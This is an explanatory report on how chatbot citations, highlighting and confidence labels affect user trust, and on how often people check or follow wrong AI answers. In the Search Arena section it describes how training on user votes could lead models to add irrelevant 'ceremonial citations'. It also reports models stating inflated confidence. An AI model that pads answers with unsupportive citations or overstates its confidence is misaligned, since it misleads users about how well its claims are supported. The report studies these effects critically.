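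The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact got a more favourable result when it asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. They usually answered correctly, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. One of the mistakes shows that an answer can be based on real data even though no source page states it. On 4 August Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, without excluding 1 August itself. A reader looking for 12,210 in the official statistics wouldn't have found it, and would have had to reconstruct the sum to find the error.

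### Why sources go missing

The best-documented reason for a missing citation is that the model answered without searching. Encarnación and colleagues found that neither ChatGPT's website nor the API cited anything when search was off. Chen and Koudas found the same link when search was optional. They sent their 651 questions through the APIs again and recorded whether the model searched. For questions where it didn't search on this rerun, 83.1% of the earlier answers had no citation, compared with 7.1% for questions where it did.

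A model may skip the search because it treats the fact as too well known to need one. The Dutch broadcaster NOS received an explanation from Gemini that Turkey's status in relation to the EU was "widely known" and didn't need a link. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and calling a fact widely known doesn't help users check it.

Many of the broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study normally try to block AI assistants from their sites and lifted the blocks only for the test, so the assistants may have fewer good pages to cite in everyday use. Radio-Canada found that 58% of ChatGPT's 108 sources were Wikipedia pages. The study suggests that an ongoing copyright lawsuit against OpenAI by CBC/Radio-Canada and other Canadian media companies may be part of the reason, but it has no direct evidence of that.

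Explanations based on companies' motives are conjecture. Searching takes time and computing power, so a company could save money by having its model search less often, but none of these researchers had access to a company's costs or its reasons for setting up the model as it did. Ouyang and Narechania infer from the screens that designers are balancing visible references against an uncluttered page. That is plausible, though they didn't ask the designers.

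A company might also want to keep readers on its own site. The Financial Times has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving through search, which the EBU and BBC cite as a sign that answers on the search page are diverting people from publishers. If so, the companies that supply the answers may benefit, but that doesn't show that they leave out links to keep readers.

Many API answers also lack sources, even though an API has no page to keep tidy and no visitors to retain. This suggests that tidiness and retention don't fully explain missing sources. Those motives could more easily explain how a company displays the sources it has, such as putting some of them in a panel that opens only when the user clicks "More".

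## How displayed citations change trust

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the recycling that the centre closes at 5 p.m. and puts a small link after the sentence. If she opens it, she may find the council's page and the right time. Even unopened, the link can make her trust the answer more, because an answer with a source looks better researched than one without.

These two effects work against each other. In the earlier example, a link cuts the time needed to check from 7 minutes to 2, which should make checking worthwhile. But if the link also makes her think the chance of an error is 5% instead of 20%, her expected loss from not checking falls from 6 minutes to 1.5, so checking still isn't worthwhile.

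### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how much citations reassure readers. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine queries. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about policies to fight inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harmful effects of climate change. Everyone read the same answer text, which came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews.

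The researchers randomly divided the participants into six groups of about 800. One group saw the AI answers alone. Three others saw them with references, coloured highlighting, or a figure for how many users had found such information helpful. A fifth group first read an explanation of how AI search works, and the sixth saw the text presented as an ordinary search result.

After each answer, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to say how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five to get a measure of trust. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend. These were the effects on both scales, with an asterisk for differences that could easily be chance:

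| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References vs plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad reference vs all valid | −0.02* | −0.01* |
| Highlighting vs plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange highlighting only vs green and orange | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Explanation of AI search vs plain AI answer | −0.01* | +0.01* |
| Helpfulness figure vs plain AI answer | +0.02* | +0.02* |
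| Low helpfulness figure vs high | −0.21 | −0.29 |

References raised the average trust rating by about 0.09 points. The evidence for this small effect is weaker than the experiment's size suggests, because each person gave nine ratings and one person's ratings tend to be similar. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups 500 times, about 3% of the shuffles produced a difference that large.

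References had a similar effect on sharing. People were 0.14 points less willing to share the text when they thought AI had written it than when they thought it was an ordinary search result, and references closed most of that gap.

To test whether reference quality mattered, the researchers altered one link in seven of the nine answers. They replaced it with a broken or invalid link in five answers and with a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the references group saw three of the seven answers in their altered form. Trust was almost the same with the bad link as without it. Given the margin of error, any drop was likely no more than about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references had added.

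Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. But most of the links in each altered answer still worked, so the experiment can't show how people would react if every link were bad. The text of the answer also stayed the same, so a reader who found the broken link had a reason to doubt the sourcing but no evidence that the answer was wrong.

The other two answers are more worrying because Google's system had already got them wrong. Its answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are policies for fighting deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". This was one of only three queries on which references clearly raised trust. The answer about vaccines gave a much narrower age range for a booster than the page it cited, but references had no clear effect on trust in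 that answer.

### Highlighting and invented approval

For the highlighting group, the researchers marked statements with valid references in green and statements with conflicting evidence online in orange. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant.

Li and Aral's experiment gives good evidence that highlighting doubtful statements lowers trust, but not that highlighting well-supported ones does, although they conclude that both do. The group shown highlighting trusted the answers less, by an average of 0.16 points, but nobody saw green (high-confidence) highlighting without orange (low-confidence) highlighting. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for the orange-only answers. If each version received about half the ratings, trust barely changed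 for the two-colour answers and fell by about 0.33 points for the orange-only ones. The green may even have offset the effect of the orange in the two-colour answers.

Lower trust was also a reasonable response to the orange marks, since other pages contradicted the marked statements. A company that judged the design by how much people trusted or shared the answers would still count it as a failure. The marks also did not make people look harder. Participants who saw them spent about 5 seconds less on each page than those who saw plain answers, though they had no links to follow to investigate a doubtful statement.

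The helpfulness figures were random numbers, between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. Showing a high figure instead of a low one changed trust more than twice as much as adding references did. Google's own explanation of how its AI search works, including its safeguards against hallucination, did not measurably change trust on average.

### Random citations, and who looks at them

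In a smaller experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small numerals that revealed a web address when pointed at. For some participants the addresses were relevant, because the researchers' software had found them by searching Google for the text of the answer. For others, the software picked addresses at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

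Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the small gain from the other four could be chance.

After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, although a gain of 0.13 could be due to chance in a study of this size. Most of the gap between relevant and random citations probably came from chance differences between the groups or the questions they asked. People could tell the two kinds apart only by pointing at a numeral, which they did for about a tenth of the answers with citations. When they did so and the citation was random, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, roughly 0.6 points lower than answers with relevant citations. A drop of that size in a tenth of the answers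 would lower the overall average by about 0.06 points, much less than the actual gap of 0.27.

People also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had looked at. This may be because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look at its citations, rather than because looking reduces trust. Suppose 100 people read the same answer. Twenty of them doubt it and would rate it 5, and the other 80 would rate it 8.5. Half of the doubters look at the citation, but only 4 of the other 80 do. Even if looking changes nobody's mind, the 14 people who looked give an average rating of 6.0, and the 86 who didn't give 8.1.

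Ding and colleagues expected this pattern. They drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means not monitoring them, which predicts that people who check already have doubts. Their experiment also found that people's trust in later answers didn't fall after they looked at a citation, even a random one. This is evidence that checking didn't damage the chatbot's reputation, though it could still have lowered trust in the answer being checked. To tell whether doubt leads to checking or checking lowers trust, researchers would have to choose at random who looks at the citations.

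A web address is also weak evidence. The woman could see from the council's web address that the source was official, but she would have to open the page to learn that the centre closes at 1 p.m.

### Votes for more citations

Citations can reassure users just by being there, and this could influence how developers train their models. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from people in 136 countries.

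They analysed the votes with a formula that allows for how strong each model is in general. In simplified form, it is

**chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + β × difference in citations),**

where σ is the same function that turns a reward model's scores into a predicted choice. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. Between two equally strong models, an answer that was one step ahead on the study's normalised scale of citations would therefore win about 55% of the time. The researchers also found a β of 0.334 for length. Longer answers have more room for citations, so length may explain part of the preference for them.

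The team then used a language model to judge whether the pages cited in about 800 conversations supported the claims they were cited for, contradicted them or were irrelevant. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes to almost the same degree (β = 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no clear association with winning votes.

Many irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot. Some led to pages on a related subject, and others accompanied claims that differed only slightly from the cited page. Votes did correlate with the kind of source cited. Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media did somewhat better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did somewhat worse. In one comparison, on a question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winner cited a news outlet's more up-to-date sports pages. The voter may have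 preferred the fresher information and ignored the citation.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding an irrelevant link would win votes. But if a developer trained a reward model on such votes, it would score irrelevant and supporting citations almost equally. Because irrelevant pages are much easier to find, using those scores to train a language model could produce more of what the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations", even if nobody at the company wanted them.

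Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on their data and combining the votes with objective measures, such as whether citations match the claims. A developer who did that could reward only citations that support a claim. Models also don't need to cite many sources to win votes. The three most successful were all reasoning models, which tended to cite fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, and each won more than 60% of its comparisons on average.

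### When sources help people reject wrong answers

The studies discussed so far measured ratings and votes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) examined whether people adopted the answers. In August 2024 they gave 308 American adults eight two-choice questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of people got right unaided.

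For each question, participants saw a ready-made response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Participants could open the links but weren't allowed to search elsewhere. They then gave their own answer and rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answer.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Justification rating when wrong |
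|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.81 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 3.90 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.44 |

When an answer had no explanation, adding sources reduced overreliance by 10 percentage points. It also reduced underreliance, because people accepted more of the right answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. When an answer had an explanation, adding sources reduced overreliance by only about 6 points.

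Opening the links seems to account for part of the benefit. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, participants got the right answer 19.5% of the time. With sources, they got it 24.2% of the time if they left the links closed and 37.0% if they opened at least one. They opened a link for about a quarter of these wrong answers. The people who opened links had chosen to, so they may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment. This doesn't affect the overall benefit measured for showing sources, because the researchers randomly chose which responses included them.

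Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The pages were on topic and mostly accurate, but participants still had to find the relevant fact and notice that it disagreed with Theta. One participant in the team's preliminary study did this while working on a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. The participant accepted ChatGPT's answer until a source showed that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

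Based on the table, an answer with sources but no explanation would lead people to more right answers than one with both only if the system were right less than about 57% of the time. For a more accurate system, adding an explanation leads people to accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones. Participants also thought that responses with both were better justified. A company with a fairly accurate chatbot therefore has a good reason to include explanations, even though they make people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

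### Ratings rose while reliance fell

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised the rating of how well it was justified from 2.81 to 3.90, but fewer people accepted it. The ratings alone would have suggested that sources make wrong answers more convincing. Li and Aral, who measured trust with ratings, reached roughly that conclusion. Both results can be true, because a person can credit an answer for showing its sources and then reject it after reading them.

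The studies also differed in how much people used the sources. Li and Aral's links worked, but references added only about 6 seconds to the time spent on each page, too little for most people to have read anything. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources added about 30 seconds when a bare answer was wrong and 11 seconds when it was right. Those participants had a definite question to answer, and 45 of them wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Li and Aral's participants only had to say what they thought of a text, and many of the queries, such as the effect of immigration on jobs, had no single fact to check the text against.

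The information a source reveals seems to matter even when researchers measure only beliefs. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested citations for a chatbot's claims about visitors to a shopping website. The chatbot might report that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their shopping carts. Pointing at the number opened a panel with the steps behind it: 67.3% had put something in a cart and 36% had reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

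In one experiment with 90 people, where every claim was correct, participants thought the claims were more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In a second experiment with another 90 people, some claims contained errors, and participants thought those claims were less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the computer code behind them. Perceived accuracy is a measure of trust, and a useful citation should change it in this way. Readers could see a mistake in the steps without leaving the answer or searching a long page for the relevant sentence.

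People may also stop being reassured by a source once they have better evidence. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with labels about sources or confidence. The labels slightly changed what participants thought of the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. In ordinary use, nobody tells people whether an answer is right, so their first impression may be the only one they form.

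Kim and colleagues got their hopeful result with sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In the EBU and BBC tests, nearly a third of the assistants' news answers had a significant sourcing problem. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links presumably wouldn't help, and might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. None of these experiments gave people wrong answers with links that didn't support them and then measured whether people acted on the answers. Such an experiment would come closest to the woman's situation if her link led to an official page about the recycling centre that didn't list its Saturday hours.

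### Questions with no fact to look up

Sources may matter less when people ask for an opinion. For *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then added information about the answers' quality and asked again. Depending on the question, the added information was a list of supporting passages, links from individual statements to passages, or a note about aspects of the topic that the answer missed.

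Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 after seeing the extra information. That information was always truthful and could be very blunt about the worse answers. For instance, an answer the model had written from memory carried a notice that it had "no traceable origin". Ordinary chatbots don't label their unsourced answers this way, so the result is better evidence for honest warnings than for citations as people usually see them. Also, six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, and everyone answered the same question twice with a strong hint in between.

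The workers' comments suggest that they valued sources for factual questions. One wrote that numbers without citations couldn't be verified. Some dismissed sources for questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best, and one commented that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". Łajewska and Balog didn't test this difference directly. They had mostly picked factual questions for the two kinds of explanation that involved sources, so the evidence for the difference comes from the workers' comments.

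The contrast makes sense, because a source can't disprove a personal preference, such as a favourite film. But when Ding and colleagues sorted their participants' questions by type, they found that people were no more likely to look at the citations for factual questions than for others, even though they trusted the answers to factual questions more.

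## How often people check, and how often they accept wrong answers

In the experiments on citations, people usually didn't open the links. But the researchers paid them to take part and often chose the questions, so participants might check more or less when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Surveys report what people say they do in ordinary use. Browsing histories and saved chats show some of what people actually do, but seldom whether the answers were right. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

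### What people say they do

In July 2026 the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, published a study in which the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK. Reeves (2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. The Brussels Times gives 41% for search without AI. It also gives the 34% figure for Google's AI search mode, but Reeves's label is probably right, because he writes on the association's behalf and a fall from 41% to 34% is about 17%, close to the 18% drop he reports when an AI Overview is present.

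The association's members earn money from visitors to their sites, and Reeves wants AI companies to pay fairly for the articles they use. So the association benefits from evidence that chatbots keep readers away. This calls for more caution about his interpretation than about the percentages. For example, he writes that habitual use "causes" people to stop at the answer, which a single survey can't establish.

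Reeves (2026) reported in a companion article, *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, that 37% of respondents did not realise that AI tools can fabricate information or sources. People who don't know this have little reason to check. But twice that share of ChatGPT users, 74%, would not click a media link, so being unaware of the risk can explain only part of the reluctance.

People who click a link aren't always checking the answer. Almost half of those who trusted a cited source said they would click at least one link, while hardly anyone said they would click a source they completely distrusted. If people clicked mainly to settle doubts, this gap would be smaller. Many may want to read more from an outlet they like.

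Other surveys have produced higher figures. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries. A third of people who had seen AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey on chatbots and news, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often clicked through to the original news sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

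Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 said they had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and only 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, though the group is too small for precise comparisons. Some of these users may have skipped the check because they never intended to act on the answer, so people who don't check aren't always overrelying.

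### What people click

Browsing records contain far fewer clicks than the surveys suggest. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page had an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a link in the summary in 1%. When it had no summary, they clicked a result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

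The 1% is a share of visits, while the survey figures are shares of people. About 12,600 of the searches produced a summary, so 1% is roughly 126 clicks. If each click came from a different person, about a quarter of the roughly 520 people who saw a summary would have clicked a source at least once that month, which is not far from the 34% in the British survey. The 1% is much harder to reconcile with a third of users "consistently" clicking through. If a third of users opened a source even half the time, about 17% of visits would include such a click. Part of the gap may arise because the surveys covered other countries and products, but people probably also overestimate how often they click.

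Pew Research Center may have missed some clicks. It didn't see the pages people saw, so it reran their searches in April and collected at most three sources from each summary. Most summaries cited at least three, and a click on a fourth would not have counted as a click on the summary.

The gap between 8% and 15% also doesn't cleanly measure how summaries affect clicking, because the searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a bank probably wants to click through to its website, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound needs only a number.

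Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension still recorded when an overview would have appeared, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups:

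| Searches | Group | Clicks to outside websites per search | Searches with no such click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Overview visible | 0.38 | 72% |
| Google produced an overview | Overview hidden | 0.61 | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | Usual Google | 0.63 | 50% |
| Google produced no overview | Extension active | 0.66 | 47% |

Overviews reduced clicks by about 38% on the searches where they appeared. On the other searches, the extension had nothing to remove, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

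These results are good evidence that page design changes how many sources people visit, but weaker evidence about whether people check answers. A person who sees no overview usually has to open a page to get an answer, so most of the extra clicks were probably to find an answer rather than to check one. Agarwal and Sen also didn't measure which group ended up with more accurate information.

More recent figures for all searches have the same limitation. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, the research firm SparkToro found that as many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. That figure includes searches with no AI answer and questions that people had no need to pursue.

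### What people write back

Chatbot users can also question an answer by replying to it. Biswas and Lin studied this in two large collections of conversations, one that users had shared publicly and another from people who had agreed to contribute their chats. They paired 489,283 answers with the user's next message and used a language model to sort the replies. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those replies, 28.7% asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. The other 71.3% did not visibly do either.

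The answers often sounded as if they were based on evidence. Software flagged 31.9% of the answers in those 368,644 pairs as invoking research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. A small manual review suggested that only about two-thirds of the flagged answers really invoked an authority, which would lower the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address.

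The 1.33% isn't the share of answers that had a source on the screen. The saved files for ChatGPT and Gemini have no field for sources that the website displayed separately from the text. Perplexity normally displays sources, but only 0.5% of its answers in this collection had web addresses in the text. The comparison therefore can't show how often users had no source to open.

The records also omit clicks and outside searches. If the woman who asked about recycling had opened the council's page, found that it agreed with the chatbot and asked her next question, she would have counted as accepting the answer without scrutiny. The 28.7% therefore leaves out much of the checking.

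It also leaves out many people who accept an answer without replying. In the original example, the woman read the closing time and closed the chat, so her conversation would have had no reply to classify. If each of the 98,007 conversations in the study ended with one more checkable answer that the user silently accepted, the share of answers that users questioned would fall from 28.7% to about 23%. Adding conversations with only one answer would lower it further.

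How often people question answers also varies widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, more than 70% of those replies contained a question or objection. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Users may object more often to technical answers because failed code is easier to notice than a false sentence in an essay.

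Users seem slightly less likely to question a finished piece of work. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares conversations where Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a piece of code, with those where it didn't. Users who received artifacts gave more direction and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. The Decoder's *polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors* gives the sample as nearly 10,000 conversations and attributes the difference to the polish of the output. That is possible, but people can also run code or proofread a document after they leave the chat, which these figures would not include.

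### How often people follow wrong advice

None of these records show whether people were right to accept an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026) could measure this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* because they controlled whether the AI was right. They gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

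Participants with access to AI could consult a version of ChatGPT beside each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, including 121 without access to AI.

People with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure is within the range that Kim and colleagues found for factual questions (68% to 83%).

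The 79.8% figure overstates the harm done by the AI, because many people would have chosen the same tempting answer on their own. Participants without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with a wrong assistant available got 31.5% right, 14.3 points fewer, but they consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, then of the roughly 80 pieces of wrong advice that people followed in every 100, about 27 (14.3 / 0.53) led to an error they would have avoided without the AI.

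Access to a correct assistant raised the score to 71.0%. If the assistant is right half the time, the average score with it is about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. On these figures, having the assistant would help if it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but write that it is "not inherently irrational". The result depends heavily on the puzzles, since wrong AI answers lower scores less on puzzles that people usually get wrong anyway.

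Participants' confidence in their answers rose more with AI than their scores did. Average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without it, a difference of 11.7 points, while scores were only about 5 points higher. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not clearly less confident than those who got less.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut scores without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice at similar rates with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%).

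The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback:

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
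| Right when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, without making them reject more correct advice. But they still followed most of the wrong advice. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

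People can test the puzzle answer "10 cents" by adding up the prices, but they have to look up when a recycling centre closes. The experiment therefore measures how readily people let an answer replace their own reasoning, and is weak evidence of how often they would open a source.

### Design, effort or habit

The best causal evidence on why people visit so few sources is about page design. Agarwal and Sen found that hiding Google's AI overviews increased clicks, and that nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Hiding a top overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding a lower one made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Google doesn't place overviews at random, so differences between the searches may explain some of that contrast.

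People didn't seem to miss the overviews. More than 95% of those in the two main groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. If overviews had saved people a lot of work, the group without them should have found searching harder. But a few seconds saved on each search could easily go undetected on a five-point scale, and may be enough to stop someone clicking.

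A reasonable wish to save effort explains more of the puzzle results. In the first two experiments, participants gained only satisfaction from being right, so even ten seconds of arithmetic may not have been worthwhile. Participants rejected more wrong advice when Shaw and Nave gave them something to lose and evidence of their mistakes. People also say they check more when the stakes are higher. Many told the Reuters Institute that they verify AI answers on subjects such as health and politics, and many of the chatbot users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they verify answers to important questions.

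But saving effort is sensible only if people know roughly how often the answers are wrong, and the participants' inflated confidence suggests that they didn't. Most had presumably used chatbots that were usually right, and without feedback they had little chance to discover that this one was wrong about half the time.

Experience could turn such a belief into a habit. In the publishers' survey, about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month said they finished their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves takes this as a sign that "familiarity breeds complacency". The difference could also arise because people who are satisfied with AI Mode's answers use it more often.

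Agarwal and Sen found that when overviews were visible, people who were comfortable with AI tools clicked 0.14 fewer times per search than people who were less comfortable. When the overviews were hidden, the two groups clicked almost equally often. The comfortable group was therefore more willing to let an overview replace a visit to a website, and didn't just click less in general. However, the study didn't assign people their level of comfort with AI, so it may reflect their age, their work or the questions they ask, as well as their past experience.

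A habit of not checking could last a long time even if the answers were often wrong, because users would catch few of the errors. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a user checks one answer in 20, chosen at random. Even if her checks never miss an error, she will catch only about one per 400 answers, or one every 40 days if she asks ten questions a day.

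## Hedges, confidence labels and highlighted text

The user in that example checks answers at random because they all look equally reliable. She would catch more errors for the same effort if the chatbot marked the doubtful ones with an *uncertainty cue*, such as a hedge ("I'm not sure, but"), a percentage, a label or coloured text. To do that, a product has to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong.

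### Estimating confidence

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common methods, one of which uses *token probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the chatbot wrote that the recycling centre closes at 5 p.m., and "5" had a probability of only 45%, a product could treat the time as doubtful. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the fact is to be true. If the model might equally well have written "17:00", the probability of "5" would be low even if the time were right.

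In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used a version of the method that avoids this problem. They gave a model a question and the model's own short answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

A product can also run the same question through the model several times and compare the answers, as Kalai and colleagues did in their agreement check. If six answers out of ten give 5 p.m., three give 1 p.m. and one gives 4 p.m., the product could assign 5 p.m. a confidence of 60%. This takes ten times as much computing and misses any error the model makes every time, perhaps because all ten answers drew on the same outdated page.

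The simplest way to produce a confidence label is to ask the model how sure it is, but Leng and colleagues found that these ratings tend to be high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites tests in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, however good or bad their explanations were.

The product then has to show the user its confidence estimate. *U-Lens* (2026) groups the options into numbers, graphics and words. If the estimate is 60%, the screen could show "60% confident", a red background behind "5 p.m.", or the sentence "I think it closes at 5 p.m., but I'm not sure". In a long answer, colour can mark one doubtful detail, whereas a single percentage doesn't show which part is doubtful.

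### Twenty flagged answers in a hundred

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a label flags 20 answers as doubtful. The label is useful but imperfect:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| Not flagged | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 20% |

A user who checks the 20 flagged answers finds 12 errors. If she checked 20 answers at random, she would find 4 on average. But the 80 unflagged answers contain 8 more errors, and she may assume that those answers are correct because they weren't flagged.

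How much that assumption costs her depends on how long a check takes. Suppose all the questions are like the one about the recycling centre, so that acting on a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes, and that a check always exposes an error. These are the total minutes she would lose to checks and wasted trips:

| What she checks | If a check takes 2 minutes | If a check takes 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 600 |
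| The 20 flagged answers | 280 | 380 |
| All 100 answers | 200 | 700 |

If a user has no links and needs 7 minutes to check an answer, she does best to check only the flagged answers, and the label saves her 220 minutes. If links cut a check to 2 minutes, she should check everything, because checking is worthwhile when an answer is more than 6.7% likely to be wrong, and even unflagged answers are wrong 10% of the time. With these faster checks, someone who used to check everything would lose 80 minutes if the label led her to check only the flagged answers.

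The label helps because it *discriminates*, meaning it separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration alone isn't enough. If the chatbot marked all 100 answers "80% confident", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user wouldn't know which ones to check.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In the example, 90% of right answers are unflagged and 60% of wrong ones are flagged, so the label ranks 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of pairs correctly. Another 42% are ties, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75.

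### What the explanations left out

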